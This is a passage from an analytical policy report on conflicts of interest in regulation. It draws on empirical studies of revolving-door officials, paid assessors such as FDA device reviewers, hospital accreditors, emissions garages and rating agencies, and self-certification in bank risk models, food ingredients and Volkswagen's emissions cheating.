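An examiner might still have admired a particular firm's work, approved more of it for that reason and later chosen to join. Three further results make this less likely:

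- Examiners were also more lenient, by about 5 percentage points, towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to find work.
- They were more lenient towards their future employers in years when firms were hiring.
- They favoured firms near their old universities, but only if they later left for private practice. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

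The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. This is strong evidence for the first account, though Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this account doesn't require any explicit deal. The overall damage to the patent system was probably modest, because examiners who later became practitioners handled only 7 percent of applications, and most of those came from firms that didn't hire them.

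Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, fit the second account better. Over one five-year period, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent clients before the agency, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting. They measured toughness by the share of losses recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on average.

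Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that this result isn't specific to the defendant. A lawyer could be tough in most cases, which would appeal to every defence firm, but go easier on the one firm that seemed about to offer a job. The SEC study would count that lawyer as strict, while the method used on patent examiners could detect the favour.

Evidence from bank supervision also gives some support to the second account. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced supervisors' careers through their published CVs. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The researchers suggest that stricter regulation makes a supervisor's knowledge more valuable to banks. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports a similar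 pattern across industries, with firms appointing 10 to 29 percent more former regulators after the rules those firms face become substantially stricter.

These hiring patterns are weaker evidence than the patent data, because they don't show how any official treated a future employer. Strict rules also make it more valuable to know the people who enforce them, so firms may be hiring for contacts as well as knowledge.

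Both accounts can be true of the same person. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite Elisabeth Kempf's finding that credit-rating analysts gave slightly higher ratings to firms they later joined but were more accurate overall. The type of work probably matters too. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few outsiders notice, but the applicant's law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter, and strictness mostly makes extra work for that firm. An SEC lawyer argues a few prominent cases and may impress opponents by arguing them well. By this reasoning, favours are most likely in routine approvals, which are also what agencies most often hand to outsiders.

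### When the official already has an employer

A detailee doesn't have to win a new job, because the lender has promised to take them back. That removes some of the temptation that patent examiners face. The agency also knows from the first day whose interests might sway the detailee, whereas nobody knows which firm an examiner will join. The agency can therefore keep a detailee away from the lender's business, but it has to enforce that rule better than NSF did in Lerner's case.

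But a lender has more influence over a detailee than a possible employer has over an examiner. The lender controls the detailee's next promotion, while the agency may not write an appraisal. None of the four agencies GAO examined in 2022 formally evaluated its detailees, because the law doesn't treat them as employees for that purpose. Some detailees also hope to change employers, and the patent data suggest that such people may favour a whole group of possible employers, which keeping them off their current employer's cases would not prevent.

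The risk of capture depends on which organisation lends the staff. A university that sells nothing the agency regulates has little reason to want lenient decisions, while a laboratory that depends on industry contracts has more. No study described here measures whether detailees at a regulator favour their lenders, so this judgment rests on incentives and related evidence.

### Fellows whose salaries a donor pays

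Sometimes a third party, such as a foundation, pays the salary of a fellow who works in a government office, so the office gets an expert for little or no money. In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office. The office's general counsel had raised concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in areas the office handled.

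In 2023, Politico made a related criticism of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics argued that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention towards those risks and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its funders did not choose the fellows.

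That reply addresses instructions from a donor but not the selection of fellows. NSF's rotators changed what the foundation funded without being told to, because they knew and valued different things from the permanent staff. A fellowship that mostly attracts people with one outlook could shift an office's priorities in the same way, even if every fellow gives honest advice. Taking fellows from several programmes with different funders might correct this, as might having permanent staff who know enough to disagree with them, but publishing the donor's name wouldn't.

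## Third-party assessments checked against later findings

An assessor's verdict is easier to judge when later evidence could prove it wrong. An agency may review the same file, a second inspector may visit the same hospital, or a company may default on a bond that a rating agency called safe. Evidence of this kind exists for medical devices, hospitals, car exhausts and corporate debt. In all four fields, the party being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor.

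### Outside reviewers of medical devices

Since 1997, US law has let the FDA accredit private organisations to do the main review of lower-risk medical devices. Most devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer can send its file straight to the FDA or hire an accredited reviewer first. High-risk devices, permanent implants and life-sustaining equipment must go straight to the FDA.

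The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) describes up to four stages:

1. The reviewer examines the file, gives the manufacturer a chance to fix any problems, and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation to clear or refuse the device.
2. The FDA checks whether it has everything it needs for a decision. If not, it puts the file on hold and asks for more.
3. The reviewer takes the FDA's questions to the manufacturer, updates the file and replies.
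4. The FDA examines the new material and decides.

If the FDA has no questions, it can decide at the second stage.

Between October 2022 and March 2026, 233 files reached a final outcome, and the reviewers had recommended clearance for all of them. The FDA cleared 203 devices and refused 9. Manufacturers withdrew 16 files, and the FDA deleted or otherwise closed the remaining 5.

These figures don't prove that a reviewer who never recommends refusal is a rubber stamp, though it may look like one. The manufacturer has had a chance to fix faults by the time the file reaches the FDA. A manufacturer that expects a bad report can also give up, redesign the device or apply to the FDA directly. The figures leave out any file that a reviewer received but never sent on, and those files would show how strict reviewers are.

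The rate of agreement is also weak evidence of the reviews' quality. The FDA cleared 96 percent of the devices on which it made a decision, so it agreed with the reviewers 96 percent of the time. Reviewers who recommended clearance for the same files without reading them would have had the same rate of agreement.

It is more useful to compare these files with those that manufacturers sent straight to the FDA. The agency's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers the direct submissions separately.

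| Fiscal years 2023 to 2025 | Files from accredited reviewers | Files sent straight to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, as a share of decisions to clear or refuse | 4.9% (9 of 184) | 4.5% (432 of 9,660) |
| Extra rounds of FDA questions per file | 0.28 | about 0.7 |
| Mean time to a decision, 2025 files | 141 days | 141 days |
| Part of that time with the FDA | 41 days | 76 days |

The FDA refused about the same share of the files reviewers sent as of other files, even though the riskiest devices can't go through the programme. If reviewers were weeding out bad devices, it should have refused a smaller share of theirs. But with only nine refusals, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 9 percent. The programme also covers only some types of device, so the two groups aren't well matched.

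The reviewers seem to help, because the FDA came back with questions less than half as often about files they had reviewed. They probably catch many of the missing tests and unclear explanations that the FDA would otherwise ask about. The FDA may also read these files less closely, which would produce the same pattern.

These comparisons treat the FDA's decision as the right answer, though the FDA can make mistakes too. Recalls and injuries among the cleared devices would be a better test of whether the reviewers missed anything.

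### No faster, and little used

Congress set up the programme to make reviews quicker and more efficient, but for manufacturers it isn't quicker, at least on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the outside reviewers, because their time is counted from when they receive a file, while the FDA's is counted only from when it accepts a file as complete. The FDA turned away about 7 percent of the 2025 files at that first check. Even allowing for this difference, there is no sign of a large time saving. Direct review isn't a demanding benchmark either, because the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records that the agency missed its goal of an average of 124 days for files from 2024.

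The FDA saves some of its own time. A file from an accredited reviewer spent 41 days with the agency instead of 76, though these are calendar days, not hours of work. By law, the FDA should decide within 30 days of receiving such a file, excluding time on hold. It did so for 87 percent of files from 2023 and 71 percent of those from 2025.

Averages for a recent year can mislead because the slowest files finish last. The previous edition of the FDA's report, which ran to December 2025, counted 215 closed files, including 187 clearances and 7 refusals. It put the mean for 2025 files at 128 days, of which the FDA used 35. Over the next three months, the FDA decided four more 2025 files, refusing two, and the mean rose to 141 days. Those four files must have taken about 300 days each to raise it that much. Six 2025 files were still open in March 2026, so the mean will probably rise again.

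Manufacturers have little reason to use an outside reviewer who doesn't save them time, and few do. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA accepted 67 files from outside reviewers and 3,867 directly from manufacturers, so the programme's share was 1.7 percent, down from more than 9 percent in 2008. At the present share, halving the FDA's time on outside reviewers' files would save less than 1 percent of its total review time.

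The FDA's distrust of outside reviewers has also held the programme back. FDA staff often repeated the reviewers' work, so a manufacturer could pay for one review and then wait for another. In 2017 the agency agreed to stop doing this routinely, but its draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 still list ending routine re-review as an objective. The agency had some grounds for caution. According to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status*, in August 2021 it withdrew recognition from one organisation, Accelerated Device Approval Services, which had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer.

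Low volume makes it harder to build trust. Two organisations handled 65 of the 67 files in 2025, so the others got almost no practice, and the FDA got almost no evidence about them.

Fully re-reviewing a random sample would let the FDA check the reviewers' work without repeating all of it. The draft commitments partly provide such a check, through audits of reviewers and retraining based on the results.

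### Hospitals that inspectors visit twice

A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, will pay it. It can show that it meets them through an inspection by state officials or by paying a private accreditor, usually the non-profit Joint Commission. If the hospital uses an accreditor, Medicare relies on the accreditor's judgment.

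The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has checked accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals, normally within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. It calculates a "rate of disparity", the share of these hospitals where the state found a serious fault that the accreditor should have reported but didn't. A serious fault is a failure to meet one of Medicare's main conditions, such as infection control. In CMS's reports to Congress from the mid-2010s, the rate for hospitals was roughly 40 percent.

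Two equally good teams can also produce a high rate. Suppose that every hospital has two serious faults and that any team, private or public, notices each fault half the time. The state would then find a particular fault that the accreditor had missed in 25 percent of hospitals (0.5 × 0.5), and at least one such fault in about 44 percent (1 − 0.75²). The accreditor would also find faults that the state missed, but the rate leaves those out. The rate is therefore good evidence that one visit misses a lot, but much weaker evidence that accreditors are more lenient than government inspectors.

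Newer figures have been slow to appear. *A summary of the CMS report to congress*, in the laboratory trade magazine MLO, says that the pandemic disrupted the reporting timetable and that the next report will cover 2022 to 2024. A CMS final rule, published in the Federal Register on June 16, 2026, changes the definition of the rate of disparity, so later rates may not be comparable with earlier ones. The rule also requires accreditors to give CMS their survey findings and to have their surveyors complete CMS's basic training. According to GAO, the rule addresses accreditors' conflicts of interest. Such conflicts can arise when an accreditor, or a related company, sells advice to the hospitals the accreditor inspects.

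*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Miranda Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared outcomes for 4.2 million older patients at 3,337 privately accredited hospitals and 1,063 hospitals that state officials had inspected instead.

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
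| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the standard of proof that the researchers had set in advance. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, but patients liked them slightly less. Lam and colleagues also found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by a rival.

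The study found that patients did about as well where Medicare relied on a private assessor as where it relied on government inspectors. That is fairly reassuring for an agency deciding whether to rely on outside assessors, though the study is often cited as evidence that accreditation is worth little. Hospitals choose which kind of inspection to have, and accredited ones tend to be larger and more urban. Adjusting for how ill the patients were doesn't remove every such difference. It is also possible that neither kind of inspection has much effect on deaths, and a fault that endangers a few patients a year wouldn't be visible in a national average.

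Hospitals also behave differently during inspections. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) examined surprise visits by the Joint Commission in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*. Among patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.0 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.2 percent in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care when watched, and that inspectors see a hospital at its best even when they arrive unannounced.

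### Garages competing for drivers

In New York, private garages do the emissions tests that cars need to stay on the road. The state restricts what they can charge, so a garage can't cut its price to attract drivers, but it can be lenient, for instance by connecting the test equipment to a cleaner car.

Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, from more than 11,000 garages, in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to break into the market.

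In the paid assessor's inequality, a nearby rival raises r, the chance that an honest report will lose the client. Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates, without retesting the cars. They allowed for differences between vehicles, but some of the extra passes could still be genuine, perhaps because drivers in competitive areas look after their cars better. That explanation fits the new garages less well.

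Other studies support the idea that customers reward leniency. Thomas Hubbard (2002) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that California drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Pierce and Snyder (2008) found in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* that when inspectors worked at more than one garage, their pass rates moved quickly towards the norm at each. The pollution auditors in Gujarat similarly changed their behaviour when the rules changed, so an agency that only tries to license honest individuals will probably be disappointed.

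California officials tested cars at random by the roadside, and *Evaluation of the California Smog Check Program Using Random Roadside Data* (Sierra Research, 2009) compared the results with the cars' earlier inspections. About a fifth of older cars that had passed at the first attempt failed at the roadside within a year, as did nearly half of those that had failed, gone for repair and then passed. Not all of these were false passes, because cars deteriorate and one that has failed once is likely to be in worse condition. But nearly half is a high failure rate for cars that a garage had recently certified as repaired.

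The state then began to score garages on whether the cars they pass also pass their next regular inspection, often at a different garage. A garage with a poor score can lose the right to test the cars most likely to be dirty. The scoring costs very little because the next inspection takes place anyway, but it works less well if the next garage is lenient too.

### Bond ratings, and who pays for them

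A credit rating agency grades a bond according to how likely the borrower is to repay it. From the 1930s, American regulators relied extensively on these grades in their own rules, for example to limit which bonds a bank could hold. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to the grades from their rules.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The companies that issued the securities paid Moody's to rate them, and many people blamed that arrangement for the bad ratings. The figure can't show whether they were right, because almost everyone underestimated how far American house prices would fall, including investors who were risking their own money.

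Rating agencies used to sell their grades to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but its main competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P), didn't follow until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower grades than Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's grades rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or were of lower quality, where it had the strongest incentive to raise them.

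This is strong evidence that issuer payment raised the grades, because the bonds and the benchmark stayed the same while S&P's source of income changed. It doesn't prove that the higher grades were less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. In *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties*, Samuel Bonsall (2014) found evidence that issuer-paid ratings predicted defaults better, perhaps because a company tells more to an agency it has hired. Assessors often depend on their clients for information as well as income, so a reform that separates the two may lose some of that information.

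More recent comparisons favour rating agencies paid by investors. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that charges its subscribers. Rapid Ratings was quicker to downgrade companies heading for default. It also changed its ratings more often, which some investors dislike because their own rules may force them to sell a bond after a downgrade.

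Competition can make a rating agency's grades better or worse, depending on who pays its competitor. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that when Fitch, which issuers pay, took a larger share of the market, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades that were worse at predicting default. But Han Xia (2014) found in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to cover it.

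Fitch gave issuers an alternative to S&P. Egan-Jones couldn't take S&P's customers that way, but it published a second opinion that could embarrass S&P. A regulator that wants more assessors in a market should therefore ask whether the new ones will compete for the same clients or check the existing assessors' work.

### Payment, switching and re-checking

| Assessor | Who pays | How easily the client can switch | Who re-checks | What later findings suggest |
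|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited device reviewers | Manufacturer | Easily, including to the FDA | The FDA, which decides every case | Fewer questions from the FDA, but no fewer refusals |
| Hospital accreditors | Hospital | Possible, but one accreditor dominates | State inspectors, for a sample | Many missed faults; patient outcomes similar to those under state inspection |
| New York garages | Driver | Very easily | State auditors, occasionally | More passes where there are more competitors |
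| Issuer-paid rating agencies | Borrower | Among a few large agencies | Nobody beforehand; defaults reveal errors | Higher grades, especially where fees are large |
| Investor-paid rating agencies | Investors | The borrower has no say | Nobody beforehand; defaults reveal errors | Lower grades and earlier warnings |

The evidence is best on payment and switching. S&P's change of customers came close to an experiment on payment, and the garages show what happens when a dissatisfied client can easily go to a competitor. The two are hard to separate, since a client who pays can normally also leave. Where they can be separated, switching probably matters more. Drivers always pay, and the fee is the same at every garage, yet leniency varies with the number of competitors. An agency that can't afford to pay assessors itself could therefore gain a good deal just by assigning them, as Gujarat did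 with its pollution auditors.

The effect of re-checking is harder to isolate, because none of these schemes varied it while holding the rest constant. In the hospital surveys, re-checks uncovered missed faults for years, but accreditors kept missing them. One likely reason is that a bad result had few consequences for the accreditors. An accreditor that did badly in CMS's sample could normally expect to keep its hospitals, whereas California's garages can lose business over a bad result.

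The checks also differ in how much expertise they require. The FDA can re-review a device file only because it employs people who could have done the original review. Anyone can see that a bond has defaulted or that a car has failed its next test, so an agency with few specialists can still judge its assessors if it waits for such results. The drawback is the delay, since banks and pension funds around the world already owned the mortgage bonds rated in 2006 by the time defaults showed that the ratings were too high.

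## What happens when firms assess themselves

A firm that assesses its own product has no client to lose, but it profits directly from a good result. Measuring how much this affects its judgment requires an independent figure to compare with the firm's own. Banks' estimates of the risk of their own loans can be compared with the number of borrowers who later default, and carmakers' figures for diesel emissions with emissions measured on the road. For food ingredients that companies declare safe, there is almost no such figure.

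### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum because banks expect governments to rescue them and so tend to hold too little. Under the first international agreement, Basel I (1988), a bank needed €8 of capital for an ordinary €100 corporate loan, however risky the borrower. This gave banks a reason to lend to riskier borrowers, who pay more interest.

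Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks keep the fixed charge or use their own statistical models. A model estimates each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and the regulators' formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) calculate in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that a €100 loan without collateral requires €5.19 of capital if the estimate is 0.38 percent and €6.09 if it is 0.54 percent. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on loans that already look safe.

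Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. But the bank built the model and supplied the data, and many banks had more than 100 models.

Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with actual defaults between 2008 and 2012 at the 45 German banks that chose to use models. These banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. They also reported estimates for the loans still waiting to move, although those estimates had no effect on capital requirements. The same banks were therefore making the same kind of forecast with and without a reason to bias it.

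When the estimated default rates determined capital, they were too low in every year. They averaged 1.8 percent, while between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the loans defaulted each year. For loans whose estimates didn't determine capital, the estimates averaged 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent of the loans defaulted each year. The recession can't easily explain the difference, because both groups of loans went through it.

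The gap was widest where shading saved the most capital:

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 | Capital required if estimates had matched defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

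In total, accurate estimates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than the banks needed for the unsecured part of these loans.

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from several banks at once. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital. A comparison of loans made before and after the reform gave a similar result. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults on loans from the year after the reform by about 1 percentage point more than on loans from the year before it. Loans still under the fixed charge showed no such change.

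The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, even among loans to the same company. Behn and colleagues could work out the interest rates, from repayments, for only a small part of the sample. A more innocent explanation is that a company tends to borrow from whichever bank's model underestimates its risk. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud and accept that this may have contributed, but they think the interest rates count against it as the main cause.

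### The same borrower, rated by several banks

In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined large loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank gave regulators its own estimate of the same borrower's default risk. The data covered 15 banks and more than 7,500 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The difference in reported risk between a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could reach 1 percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical set of loans by as much as a third. Differences in boldness between banks don't fully explain this, because Plosser and Santos found that the same bank's estimates also rose and fell with its capital. The pattern was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less. Plosser and Santos drew the same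 conclusion in the published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

This comparison shows which banks were more optimistic than their partners, but not which were right. The benchmark was the middle estimate for each loan, and on average only two or three of the 15 banks shared each loan. An earlier Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks also found large differences in default estimates, but only a few banks whose estimates were consistently high or consistently low. Good-faith differences in how banks model risk probably account for much of the variation. The German study is stronger evidence of bias because it can compare estimates with actual defaults.

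### Why supervisors missed it, and the floors that followed

Supervisors examined one model at a time, and safe borrowers rarely default. A bank might have 200 loans and estimate their default rate at 0.06 percent, the average estimate in the safest German group. At the true rate of 0.53 percent, about one borrower a year would default. But even if the bank's estimate were correct, at least one would default about one year in nine, so a single bad year would prove little. Behn and colleagues could see the bias because they pooled some 238,000 observations from all the banks. Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates. The evidence is consistent with capture, as Behn and colleagues acknowledge, but equally consistent with supervisors doing their best.

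In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on limits on banks' own models. An input floor stops a bank from entering a default probability below a set minimum, which is 0.05 percent for companies. An output floor stops its total capital requirement from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. The EU began phasing in the output floor in 2025. The European Central Bank also sent about 100 staff on more than 200 visits to inspect banks' models.

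The German figures, though only a rough guide, suggest that a typical bank could have left its estimates unchanged under the output floor. The floor applies to a bank's total, and across the German sample the requirement on modelled loans averaged about 80 percent of the requirement on the others, which would have put a typical bank above the floor. If the floor had applied to the safest group of loans alone, it would have raised the requirement from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. The floor limits the worst understatement without making the estimates accurate, and it makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold more capital than they need.

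### Ingredients that companies declare safe

American law has required the FDA's approval for new food additives since 1958, but Congress exempted substances that are "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts. A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies. It must conclude that the ingredient is safe and that this is common knowledge among the relevant scientists, but it doesn't have to tell the FDA. If it chooses to, the agency may reply that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient.

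*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made the safety decision in 451 voluntary notices from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made it in 22 percent of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13 percent, and an expert panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultants in the other 64 percent. No company in the sample used a standing panel chosen by a third party.

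Ten people filled 43 percent of the seats on the 290 panels, and at least one of them sat on 78 percent of the panels. One person sat on 128. Neltner and colleagues doubt that a shortage of experts explains this, since many universities teach toxicology and food science. Regular members may understand the procedure better than newcomers, but a consultant who is often invited also has future invitations to lose, like an auditor with a valuable client.

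None of this shows that the ingredients were unsafe. Neltner and colleagues, several of whom worked for the non-profit Pew Charitable Trusts, didn't assess the safety decisions themselves and say their results can't prove bias. They also had to leave out the roughly 1,000 ingredients that they estimate the FDA never heard about.

The FDA's own reviews are the closest thing to an independent check. By 2026 it had closed 1,215 notices, including 231 (19 percent) that it stopped evaluating without reaching a conclusion, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). A company can ask the FDA to stop, and under the present rules it faces no regulatory consequence for doing so. Some of these companies may have had a weak case and others an incomplete file, so 19 percent isn't the rate at which companies wrongly judged their ingredients safe. The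 figure also excludes ingredients whose makers never sent a notice.

Sometimes a firm has made no assessment for the regulator to check. Around 2010, after reports of deaths and serious injuries among young drinkers, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was safe, and none had. Neltner and colleagues found no other occasion in those 15 years when the FDA had asked a company for a safety decision it hadn't submitted.

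Harm from an ingredient is easiest to detect when it is quick and severe. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, a new ingredient, and the company recalled the dish. The FDA announced in 2024 that tara flour didn't meet the GRAS standard. If an ingredient slightly raised the risk of heart disease over 20 years, the harm would be far harder to trace.

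### Proposals to require notice

In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notices compulsory, with seven exceptions. The official record of the proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), lists December 9, 2026 as the comment deadline, so the rule is not yet final. If the rule is finalized, companies would have about 20 months from publication to comply.

Under the proposal, the FDA would learn what is in the food supply, but companies wouldn't have to wait for its answer before selling an ingredient. Gibson Dunn's lawyers note that a company could start selling an ingredient before sending a notice. If it sent none, the FDA would take that into account when choosing which ingredients to review. For one year, companies could file a short form without safety data for ingredients already on sale. Sherman (2026) reports in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications,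 requests comments* that officials confirmed in October that qualifying ingredients would stay exempt from approval.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too weak or goes too far. The consumer group CSPI (2026) called it an important step but objected that the FDA still wouldn't see the safety evidence for chemicals already in use. The food lawyer Brian Sylvester doubts that all of it will survive in its present form, because the FDA used to say it had no power to demand notices (Morrison Foerster, *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure*, 2026). Congress could settle whether the FDA has that power, but in August no bill before it had bipartisan support. New York's legislature passed its own disclosure requirement, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it (Post-Journal, *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill*, November 2026).

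Compulsory notice would also give the FDA more files to read. Gibson Dunn points out that the agency has not estimated how many staff it would need.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Car makers in the United States run their own exhaust tests and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issues a certificate before a model goes on sale. The test takes place in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. The EPA repeats the test on a sample of models.

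Volkswagen wrote engine software that could detect an emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved while the wheels turned. During the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, which reduced wear on the equipment and let the company avoid fitting better equipment. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help to form smog, then rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

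Researchers found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected the American versions to be cleaner because American limits were stricter, and it paid a team at West Virginia University to measure three of them. The team put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle.

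*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported road tests of three diesel cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory, so the instruments and the cars' condition were unlikely to explain their high emissions on the road.

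Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception that September, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't certify its next models without an explanation. The university's project had cost less than $100,000. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. The risk of such losses evidently hadn't deterred the company, presumably because the people responsible thought they would never be caught.

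The EPA's check failed because it repeated the manufacturer's test. Repeating a measurement catches an assessor who writes down a false number, as in Gujarat, but Volkswagen's numbers were accurate. The cars ran clean in the laboratory, and their software responded to the EPA's laboratory just as it did to Volkswagen's. The EPA owned portable instruments but had used them mainly on trucks, after a scandal over truck engines in the 1990s.

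In Europe, cars could exceed the emissions limit on the road without any software that recognised the test, because manufacturers tuned engines to the test's gentle acceleration and mild temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation found in 2014 that 15 modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit in real driving. The European Commission's own research centre had reported a similar problem in 2011, but road tests didn't become part of approval until 2017, so the delay came more from slow rule-making than from ignorance. The EPA acted faster. Within a week of making the Volkswagen case public, it told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions they couldn't know in advance.

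### What self-certification has in its favour

Self-certification costs the agency little, and a product can go on sale as soon as the firm is satisfied with it. By comparison, a manufacturer that submits a medical device to the FDA waits an average of about 141 days. For a low-risk product, that delay may do more harm than the occasional false declaration.

The firm also usually knows its product better than any outsider. The German data support this, even though the banks' estimates were too low. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. The interest rates the banks charged, with their own money at stake, also reflected what they knew. A regulator may therefore learn more from the figures a firm uses to run its business than from those it prepares for the regulator.

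American vehicle safety is the best-known example of large-scale self-certification. By law, the federal standards must be objective, so that the car maker and the road safety agency, NHTSA, can run the same test and expect the same result. If a car fails or proves dangerous, the maker must repair it for free, and injured people can sue.

Lawsuits can uncover what both the firm and the agency have missed or ignored. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some of the company's engineers had known for about ten years that the switch could slip. NHTSA staff had twice considered investigating and decided against it, partly because they didn't understand how the airbags depended on the switch. The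 parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in 2010, sued the company, and an engineer working for their lawyer took switches apart and discovered that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number.

Approval before sale probably wouldn't have prevented those deaths, because the federal standards didn't cover the fault. It also didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, even though its cars needed a certificate before sale in both the United States and Europe. In both cases, someone independent of the manufacturer exposed the problem by examining cars already on the road.

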